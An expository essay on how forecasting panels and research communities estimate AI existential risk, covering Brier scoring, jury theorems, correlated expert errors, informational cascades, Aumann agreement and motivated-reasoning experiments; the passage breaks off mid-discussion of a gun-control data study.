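# Testing beliefs and managing bias when groups reason about AI risk

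## What groups are judging when they judge AI risk, and how judgment is scored

Several groups now try to judge how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause harm on a very large scale. The worst outcomes they consider are human extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Researchers call either one an existential catastrophe, though definitions vary slightly between studies. Nobody has data on how often AI destroys a civilization, so the estimates depend on how people interpret indirect evidence. People mostly interpret it in groups, among colleagues who share their training and often their conclusions.

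### The groups and their questions

Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems under human control. Some work in universities and nonprofits. Others work at the companies that build the systems, where staff also have to judge the risk of their own products. Policy institutes such as RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advise governments. Much of the argument about AI risk takes place in public on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

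Forecasting panels bring several of these groups together. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists experts including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. The panel also has 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, generalists with a top record in earlier tournaments on short-run questions. Some became superforecasters through a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

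Many of LEAP's questions concern near-term capabilities and their effects, and their answers will be known within a few years. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. In the first rounds, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. A later round, which the institute describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered company valuations, hiring and the building of very large data centers.

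Timelines are harder because they forecast when AI will reach some general level of ability, often "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and the date depends heavily on what the asker means by that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose text language models drafted and human researchers checked, cites Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. The median date in that survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Even with the definition fixed, a change of framing can move the estimates by 10 to 15 years. Wording does not explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different estimates.

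The chance of catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)", is the hardest thing to judge. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that analysts cannot even list the events that need probabilities, because nobody has thought of many of the risks. They attribute this partly to what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. A group can therefore go wrong by failing to imagine a scenario as well as by misjudging one.

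### Why errors are hard to notice

A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but forecasts of human extinction usually run to 2100, and extinction can happen at most once. If humanity is still here in 2100, someone who said 10% and someone who said 0.1% can both claim to have been right. Forecasts of AI timelines also take years or decades to resolve, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

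Selection also biases judgments of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. They set aside the opposite bias because, they argue, those who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it does not help a group that wants to know whether its belief is true. Selection could also favor people who doubt the risk. An engineer who expects AI to kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it, so those who stay will tend to doubt the danger, and their salaries depend on the work.

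Funding raises the same worry about forecasters. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a recommended grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the panel, under the funder's program on risks from advanced AI. A critic would want to know about this link, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts lean one way, and LEAP's median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the AI companies do. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

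### Calibration and the Brier score

When outcomes are known, researchers can measure judgment. They first check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, ran this check on 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter periods from drier ones but were far too sure of rain.

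Calibration alone is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody which days will be wet. The score that Brier proposed captures both qualities. For yes-or-no questions, in the version that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, one takes the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over the questions:

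$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the forecast, *o* the outcome and *N* the number of questions. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is total confidence in the wrong answer every time, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs to 2 and his figures are twice as large.)

Suppose two forecasters answer the same five questions. They lean the same way on each, but the bold one is always 95% sure and the cautious one is always 70% sure.

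| Question | Did it happen? | Bold forecast | Squared gap | Cautious forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (1) | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Yes (1) | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 3 | No (0) | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Yes (1) | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 5 | No (0) | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.1825** | | **0.17** |

Both forecasters were on the right side four times out of five. The cautious one wins narrowly because the bold one's single miss scores 0.9025, more than all the other entries in that column combined. The best level of confidence here would have been 80%, the share of questions they got right, for a score of 0.16. As Brier intended, a forecaster does best under his rule, on average, by stating what she really believes rather than hedging or feigning certainty.

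But five questions are too few to show much. If question 4 had gone the other way, the bold forecaster would have won, 0.0025 to 0.09. A person who is rightly 95% sure of each of five independent answers will miss at least one about 23% of the time, so the miss is weak evidence of overconfidence.

### Probabilities close to zero

The difficulty grows near the ends of the probability scale, where many estimates of catastrophe lie. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), AI experts put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. If humanity survives, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome will be 0.0009 and about 0.00001. Answering one ordinary question with "50%" adds 0.25, which is hundreds of times the difference between the two.

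Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. The other also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. Under the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion questions for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, reduces this to about a hundred million. But it is lopsided, giving an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens and almost none to one who habitually says 1% for one-in-a-million events.

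The number of questions needed is enormous largely because of the setup. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects them alike, and the trillion shrinks to tens of thousands. If every question concerns a rare event, a few hundred are enough. If each of 300 independent events had a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be about 5%, so seeing none happen would be strong evidence against the 1% figure. Ruling out one in a thousand in the same way takes about 3,000 events. A more serious problem is that nobody has 300 questions that resemble human extinction by AI. A good record on rare bank failures or rare storms helps only if the skill carries over, and we can't tell that from the score.

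### Is a single probability the right answer?

Without a score, a forecaster has to defend her estimate by explaining how she arrived at it. She can take the outside view, which starts from how often similar things have happened, as an insurer does when pricing a driver's policy from the accident records of similar drivers. Or she can take the inside view, which starts from the details of the case, as an engineer does when working through how a particular bridge might fail. Most careful forecasters use both.

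Narayanan and Kapoor think that neither the outside view nor the inside view works for estimating the risk of human extinction from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparison classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The inside view requires a theory that others can check. Astronomers have one for asteroids, since they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones. AI forecasters have only loose assumptions, such as that a machine will need about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard probabilities of AI extinction as guesses.

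In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief, Lohn (2026) objects to expressing the risk as a single probability. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star for certain, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility reflects your ignorance of the hidden faces, not the randomness of the roll. Lohn argues that nearly all the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from this kind of ignorance.

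Lohn would therefore have experts divide the number 1 into three parts: certainty that catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). An expert who says "25%" may hold [*C*, *N*, *I*] = [0.25, 0.75, 0], which means that she is unsure only about how chance will turn out, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which means that she has almost no evidence either way. A skeptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could even share the same Belief, 0.0005, and differ only in how certain they are that catastrophe will not happen and in how much they do not know. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

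Those questions seem worth asking whatever one thinks of the mathematics, which has problems. Lohn combines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe and gets a joint Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on how he treats the remainder and which rule he applies. He concedes that this is an important shortcoming. The final probability also depends on how one converts back to it. If the ignorance is split evenly between the two outcomes, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] becomes roughly 50% instead of 25%. And hardly any outcome could count against an expert whose Belief is 0.001 and whose Plausibility is 0.997. Lohn aims mainly for clearer communication, with accuracy second, but a group that uses such judgments loses some of its ability to catch its own errors.

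Scott Alexander defends plain probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He notes that a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both get 50%, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes. It is not meant to show how much the speaker knows, which people can ask about separately. Without numbers, people would have to use words like "unlikely", which covers both 5% and 25%, even though a space agency would plan a Mars mission quite differently for each. He grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about elections.

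Decisions about AI also depend on an estimate of the risk when nobody states one. The forum post *High-level overview on how to go about estimating "p(doom)"* recommends starting from decision thresholds, the probabilities at which a different choice would become the right one. A government that declines to act has in effect placed the risk below its threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar implicit judgment when they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A commenter under their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable.

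This reply correctly shows that every decision relies on some probability, but it doesn't show that the stated probability is any good. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander on the principle, but they object that people give an unsupported number the authority of a measured one. Some people inside the forums share part of this worry. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* favors quantifying uncertainty in general, but argues that a 15% chance of doom differs in structure from the chance that a bridge collapses. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, adds that an average can hide whether we live in a high-risk world or a low-risk one, which is what matters most for strategy.

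### Practices of challenge and kinds of evidence

Since events so rarely correct these beliefs, groups try to correct them deliberately. In red-teaming, a group assigns people to find the flaws in an argument or plan. (The term also refers to attacking AI models to expose their weaknesses, which is a separate activity.) In structured dissent, a group assigns some members to argue against the majority, as a devil's advocate does. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree jointly design tests to decide between their views. They also look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind about the larger dispute. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions so that organizers can score and combine the forecasts. For outside review, a group gives its reasoning to people with no stake in the conclusion.

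Several kinds of evidence bear on whether testing beliefs and managing bias make a group's beliefs more accurate, and each has limits. A theorist can prove that a group of a certain design will settle on the wrong answer, given certain assumptions about its members, but the proof doesn't show whether real people fit those assumptions. Experimenters can isolate a practice's effect by assigning groups to it at random. However, they usually use short tasks whose answers they already know, and the participants have little invested in the result. Tournaments use real forecasters and real events, though only short-run questions resolve soon enough to score, and the participants are volunteers. Surveys show what people believe and what pressures they report, but not who is right. Case reports include details the other methods lack, such as who raised a criticism and whether anyone changed course,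 but the cases are selected because they make good stories.

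## Formal models of when groups get things right or wrong

A hundred people who study a question may be far more accurate as a group than any one of them, or hardly more accurate at all. Much depends on how they formed their opinions. Mathematicians and economists have built simple models of this, with numbers that are easy to check by hand.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest of these models in 1785. In it, a group votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, so one member being wrong doesn't make another more or less likely to be wrong. Condorcet showed that the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

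If three people are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 people the figure is 75%, and with 101 it is 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right 2% of the time.

The weak point of jury theorems is the assumption that jurors' votes are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, warn that a secret ballot does not guarantee this. Jurors who never speak to one another have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lies convincingly, many jurors will make the same mistake. A shared language, method or working hypothesis has the same effect.

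Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the Condorcet jury theorem that allows for misleading shared evidence. In their version, large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. Suppose the shared evidence supports the right answer in 80% of cases, and each member is then 70% likely to be right. In the other 20% it misleads, and each member is only 30% likely to be right. One person alone is right 62% of the time. In a huge group, about 70% of members vote correctly when the evidence is good, but only about 30% do when it misleads, so the majority is right 80% of the time, and adding more members can't raise that figure.

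People who judge AI risk mostly read the same papers and benchmark scores, so this version fits them better than Condorcet's. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that the available evidence may not settle a question even for someone who interprets it perfectly, which seems likely for any forecast that runs to 2100.

Condorcet also assumed that every member is equally likely to be right. If someone who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better to let her decide. This favors small expert panels only if someone can identify the experts, and Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that any stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, may be misleading. For AI catastrophe, there is no record of scored forecasts to use in choosing them.

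### How many independent opinions is a group worth?

Dependence comes in degrees. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent estimates a set of overlapping ones is worth. If *n* people make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, the answer is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

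The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. If one person's error has variance σ², the average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*, and the average of *n* errors with pairwise correlation *r* has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula. For 100 people with *r* = 0.3, *m* is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| People in the group | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
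|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

We can think of each person's error as having a personal part and a part shared with everyone else. Averaging cancels the personal parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. So however many people join, the group's average is never more accurate than that of 1/*r* independent members, where *r* is the correlation between members' errors.

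*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects figures on how strongly real experts' judgments correlate. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other researchers found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. By the formula, a correlation of 0.60 makes the thirteen *Time* forecasters equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

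That is probably too harsh, because these are correlations between opinions and the formula needs correlations between errors. Two perfect forecasters would agree on everything and make no errors. Measuring *r* properly requires knowing the outcomes, so nobody can measure it for AI catastrophe.

The model can still help a group decide whom to add. Broomell and Budescu describe a result from Robin Hogarth's work on how decision makers should combine advice, which shows that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can help more than one who is individually more accurate. Suppose a forecaster's error has variance 1. Averaging her forecast with that of an equally accurate colleague whose errors correlate 0.6 with hers lowers the variance to 0.8. Averaging it instead with that of a less accurate outsider, whose errors have variance 1.5 but are uncorrelated with hers, lowers it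 to 0.625.

This is a good argument for outside review, as long as the outsider's errors are unrelated to the group's. Having different opinions about the same evidence may not be enough to ensure that. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between experts depends most on how strongly the pieces of evidence correlate with one another. AI forecasters might weigh benchmark scores, computing power and investment differently and still reach similar answers, because all three have risen together.

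### How a group locks onto the wrong answer

People also copy one another, and can have good reason to. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose in sequence, each seeing what earlier people chose but not what they knew. At some point it becomes rational to follow the others regardless of one's own evidence. From then on, people's choices reveal nothing new, and the group is in an informational cascade.

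Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three and tries to announce correctly whether the claim is true or false. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin. In this case, the claim is true.

Ana speaks first and goes by her clue. Ben can tell from her answer what her clue was. If his clue matches hers, he gives the same answer. If it conflicts, the two clues cancel out and he flips a coin. There are three possible results:

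- Both say "true". Either both clues are right (2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9), or Ana's is right, Ben's is wrong and the coin lands on Ana's side (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/9). The total is 5/9.
- Both say "false". Either both clues are wrong (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9), or Ana's is wrong, Ben's is right and the coin lands on Ana's side (1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/9). The total is 2/9.
- They disagree, with the remaining probability of 2/9.

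Carla speaks next. If Ana and Ben disagreed, she knows that their clues conflicted and cancel out, so she goes by her own clue, just as Ana did. If they agreed, she follows them even against her own clue. Say both answered "true" and Carla's clue points to "false". Two "true" answers have probability 5/9 if the claim is true and 2/9 if it is false, which is 5 to 2 in favor. Her clue counts 2 to 1 against. The combined odds are 5 to 4 in favor, so she says "true". Dev, who speaks after her, learns nothing from her answer, because she would have said "true" with either clue, so he and everyone after him are in the same position she was.

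Let *W* be the chance that the group locks onto the wrong answer. This happens straight away with probability 2/9. With probability 2/9 the process starts over, and the chance is *W* again. So *W* = 2/9 + (2/9)*W*, which gives *W* = 2/7, or about 29%.

One person with one clue, like Ana, is wrong 33% of the time, so a queue of a thousand people is hardly more accurate than she is. If 101 people with the same clues wrote down their answers before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong in far fewer than 1 case in 1,000. Cascades also start quickly, with only about a 0.05% chance that none has begun after ten people.

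Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even after a million people have copied those before them, a public clue weaker than any one person's private clue can be enough to make the next person rely on her own evidence again. They also find that a cascade of copying begins at once if the best-informed person speaks first and the others know she is the best informed. It may therefore be better for her to speak late, which in a research group would mean hearing the junior staff before the director.

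The model depends on people revealing very little. Ben can say only "true" or "false". If he could state a probability, he would say 80% when his clue matched Ana's and 50% when it didn't, and Carla could work out what he had seen. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee that people generally converge on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range. So forecasters who publish probabilities may be safer from cascades than people who only decide whether to sign an open letter. But Carla can decode Ben's number only if she knows how he arrived at it. The laboratory experiments in the next section test whether people copy as readily as the model implies.

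### Why reasonable people can stay apart

Ana, Ben and Carla would all agree if they shared their clues. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that under certain conditions people must agree even without sharing their evidence. In his model, two people start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence. They then see different evidence, and each arrives at a probability for some event. If those two probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows that she knows them, and so on without end.

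Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people regard every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other their figures, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had tossed several times without knowing how often the other had, a single exchange might not be enough. But if they kept announcing their revised figures, they would eventually agree.

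The proof starts with two people, Ida and Jon, who have the same prior. If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, there is a set of possible situations, including the real one, throughout which Ida's probability is the same number, whatever evidence she has. That number is therefore also her average over the set, which equals the prior probability of the event within the set. The same reasoning applies to Jon over the same set, and because he and Ida have the same prior, their probabilities are equal.

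People do disagree, often with others they respect. Aumann thought this might count against the economist John Harsanyi's view that people's probabilities should differ only when their information differs. He did not think it conclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people might also disregard unpleasant information, which would be motivated reasoning.

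People can also continue to disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance that advanced AI is dangerous at 1% and a worried colleague puts it at 40%. They then see a result that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. The rules of probability require both to multiply their odds by three, which moves the skeptic to 3% and the colleague to 67%. They agree entirely about what the result means, but they are further apart in percentage points than before. Five independent results of that strength would move the skeptic past 50%, but such evidence is hard to get.

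People who start with the same estimate can end up disagreeing because they trust a source differently. Suppose two people both put the probability of a danger at 10%, and then an AI company warns that its own product may be dangerous. One regards this as an admission against interest, four times as likely if the danger is real, and moves to 31%. The other thinks the company would say so either way, to make the product sound powerful, and stays at 10%. A third person, who thinks companies talk up imaginary dangers to distract from real ones, might even lower their estimate. In Aumann's terms, their priors differed all along, since a prior includes beliefs about who is reliable. To settle the disagreement, they would have to discuss the company's record rather than the warning itself. Differences like these could help explain why concerned and skeptical forecasters failed to converge in a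 project described in a later section.

### Whether to defer

If other people's opinions are evidence, a person has to decide how far to let them override her own judgment. Gregory Lewis and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave opposite answers on this within weeks of each other, and people on the forums where AI risk is debated took up the argument.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for almost complete deference. On this view, how a claim seems to you should count no more than how it seems to someone equally capable, and you should end up believing roughly what an ideal consensus of experts would believe. Lewis uses day traders to illustrate what happens when people trust their own judgment too much. Condorcet's theorem and the averaging formula both support this view, because a person who disagrees with many independent and equally able peers is usually wrong.

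Yudkowsky, an AI-safety writer who founded LessWrong, argues against this attitude in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He accepts that people should doubt themselves when they disagree with a stock price, since anyone who knew better could make money by correcting it. But many institutions have no such mechanism, and good ideas can go unused because nobody gains by adopting them. He therefore argues that people should examine the incentives case by case instead of following a general rule about trusting experts. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) places the book between excessive respect for prestigious institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, another reader agrees with Yudkowsky but finds the point fairly obvious and has never encountered the extreme modesty he attacks, although Lewis's essay comes close to it.

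The disagreement is partly about psychology. A commenter on Lewis's essay suggested that Lewis sees overconfidence as the larger problem among committed effective altruists, while Yudkowsky sees underconfidence and thinks people trying to cure arrogance easily overcorrect. Researchers could in principle test which problem is larger by scoring forecasts people make with and without deferring to others.

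Both positions have problems when applied to AI catastrophe. Someone who wants to defer has to choose whom to defer to, and in the 2022 tournament the AI experts' estimated probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Choosing between them takes the kind of personal judgment that Lewis distrusts. Yudkowsky can fairly say that no market corrects the consensus, since nobody can collect on a bet on extinction, but nothing corrects his own model either.

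### Reporting two numbers

Lewis and Yudkowsky need not disagree about what people should say in public. Lewis distinguishes "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". Someone might put a claim at 80% on her own reading of the evidence and at 60% after accounting for her peers' views. Lewis thinks she should act on the 60%, but that the 80%, her independent impression, is usually more useful to publish because others can combine it with their own.

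Suppose Ruth has studied a claim and thinks it is 80% likely to be true. Sam knows nothing about it, defers to her and also says 80%. Tess, who starts at 50%, hears both estimates and assumes they are independent. She multiplies their odds, 4 to 1 each, to get 16 to 1, or about 94%, although only Ruth has any evidence. If Sam had said "50% on my own reading, 80% after listening to Ruth", Tess would have stopped at 80%.

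The cascade model supports the same practice. Carla's private clue is lost because she can announce only one thing. If she could say "my own clue points to false, but on balance I believe it's true", Dev would learn her clue as well as her overall view. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a cascade with a group whose members can see one another's clues. In that group, an early mistake does not last, because enough contrary clues will overturn it. They also note that a group may do better if nobody sees the early choices until several people have chosen. A research group can apply this by having everyone write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

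When group members report their views separately, they can't copy each other's answers, but their errors may still not be independent. A researcher who has spent ten years among people with one view of AI may sincerely report as her own an impression she mostly absorbed from them. If every member's judgment rests on the same few papers, the group provides only as much evidence as a handful of independent people would.

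### Reasoning as a tool for argument

All these models assume that people process evidence honestly. *Why do humans reason?*, a 2011 article by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, instead proposes that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and evaluate their arguments. That would explain why people reasoning alone gather support for what they already believe, as a lawyer does when preparing one side of a case. This does no harm if a capable opponent is preparing the other side. People tend to scrutinize their own arguments less than those of people who disagree with them, so a group whose members really disagree can reach better conclusions than they would separately.

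Jonathan Evans, a psychologist who studies reasoning, replied in a commentary that reasoning is for thinking and not just for arguing, since people also use it to imagine possibilities and plan for them. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, has argued that early humans needed to reason about practical problems such as foraging and making tools. Claims about what a mental ability evolved to do are also hard to test. But the advice for groups could hold even if the evolutionary story is wrong, because it depends on whether people judge opponents' arguments better than their own, which experimenters can check. Mercier and Sperber expect discussion to help only when people disagree and still want the right answer. When people already agree, they all add arguments for the same side, which is likely to produce group polarization.

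Suppose that 95 of the 100 researchers at an institute agree that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or that it could not. If they judged independently, and each was more likely to be right than wrong, they are almost certainly correct. If their errors correlate at 0.3, their agreement provides about as much evidence as that of three independent people. If they formed their views in a cascade, it may provide only as much as that of two. The headcount is the same in each case, and we can't work out from a theorem which case applies. To find out, somebody would have to learn what each researcher had read, who spoke first and who kept quiet.

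## Experiments on motivated reasoning and group pressure

Real people, unlike the idealized ones in most of the formal models, may interpret evidence to suit themselves, keep it to themselves, or drop their own view because everyone else in the room holds a different one. Psychologists and economists have tested for these failures in the laboratory, and some of the best-known findings have held up much less well than others.

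### Wanting a conclusion to be true

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the early experiments and distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Reasoning toward a directional goal is what people usually mean by motivated reasoning. Kunda argues that people doing this still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the unwelcome conclusion if they can't. Their goal affects which facts and rules they remember while building the case, and they don't notice that a different goal would have brought different ones to mind.

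One of her own experiments tested for this by having men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. That difference alone doesn't prove motivated reasoning, since heavy consumers may already have had reasons to think caffeine safe. But men who consumed a lot presumably had the same beliefs about it, and they were no more skeptical than other men. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious, so the extra skepticism came from people who had something to lose if the article was true.

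In a later experiment by Sherman and Kunda, participants read a detailed description of a study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Participants who were threatened by the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound. They still rated the strong parts of the study above the weak parts, though not as highly as other participants did. A biased reader can therefore still read carefully, and a long list of sensible criticisms doesn't show that the critic was impartial.

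*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs than on arguments they already agreed with. They also looked harder for ways to refute the conflicting arguments and judged them weaker.

### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

In the most famous experiment in this area, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The students first saw only a study's result. They then read about its methods, some criticisms and the researchers' replies, and rated the study and any change in their own views on scales from −8 to 8.

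Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online. The first row of the table shows how much better people thought the study favoring deterrence was conducted than the other study. The second row shows how far people said their attitude had moved after seeing both studies. Positive numbers mean a move toward supporting the death penalty.

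| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advantage of the pro-deterrence study | +3.1 | −1.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| Self-reported change in attitude | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

In both experiments, each side thought the study it agreed with was better. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and it is a solid finding.

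The study in the second row is the source of a much stronger claim, that giving both sides the same balanced evidence drives them further apart. But that claim relies on students' own reports of how their views changed. According to Guess and Coppock, researchers who instead compared attitudes measured before and after found no such polarization. In four studies by Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), people rated essays in a biased way, and on capital punishment they also reported becoming more extreme. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes a moderate person more extreme, but not often.

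Guess and Coppock point out a more basic flaw. Every student in the 1979 experiment read the same two studies, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of the evidence. In their own larger experiment, they randomly assigned nearly 700 people to read various pairs of reports, each of which could favor deterrence, contradict it or find no effect. Among people with moderate starting views, each report in favor raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each report against lowered it by about 0.24. People with extreme views moved in the same directions, though the effect of the favorable reports on them was too small to distinguish from chance. Support for the death penalty itself hardly changed in either group.

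So people judge evidence they dislike unfairly, but their beliefs still move a little toward it. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) similarly argues that the wider literature does not justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is everywhere or inevitable.

### Are clever people more biased?

If people reason to defend what they already believe, the best reasoners might be the most biased, because they can build the strongest case. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. They gave each person a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. They told some people that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and told others that the same numbers compared cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

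The table is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. These data favor gun control, because crime rose in 75% of the cities with it (223 of 298) and 84% of those without it (107 of 128). But readers who mainly notice the large number 223 may conclude that gun control makes crime worse. In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people got the answer wrong.

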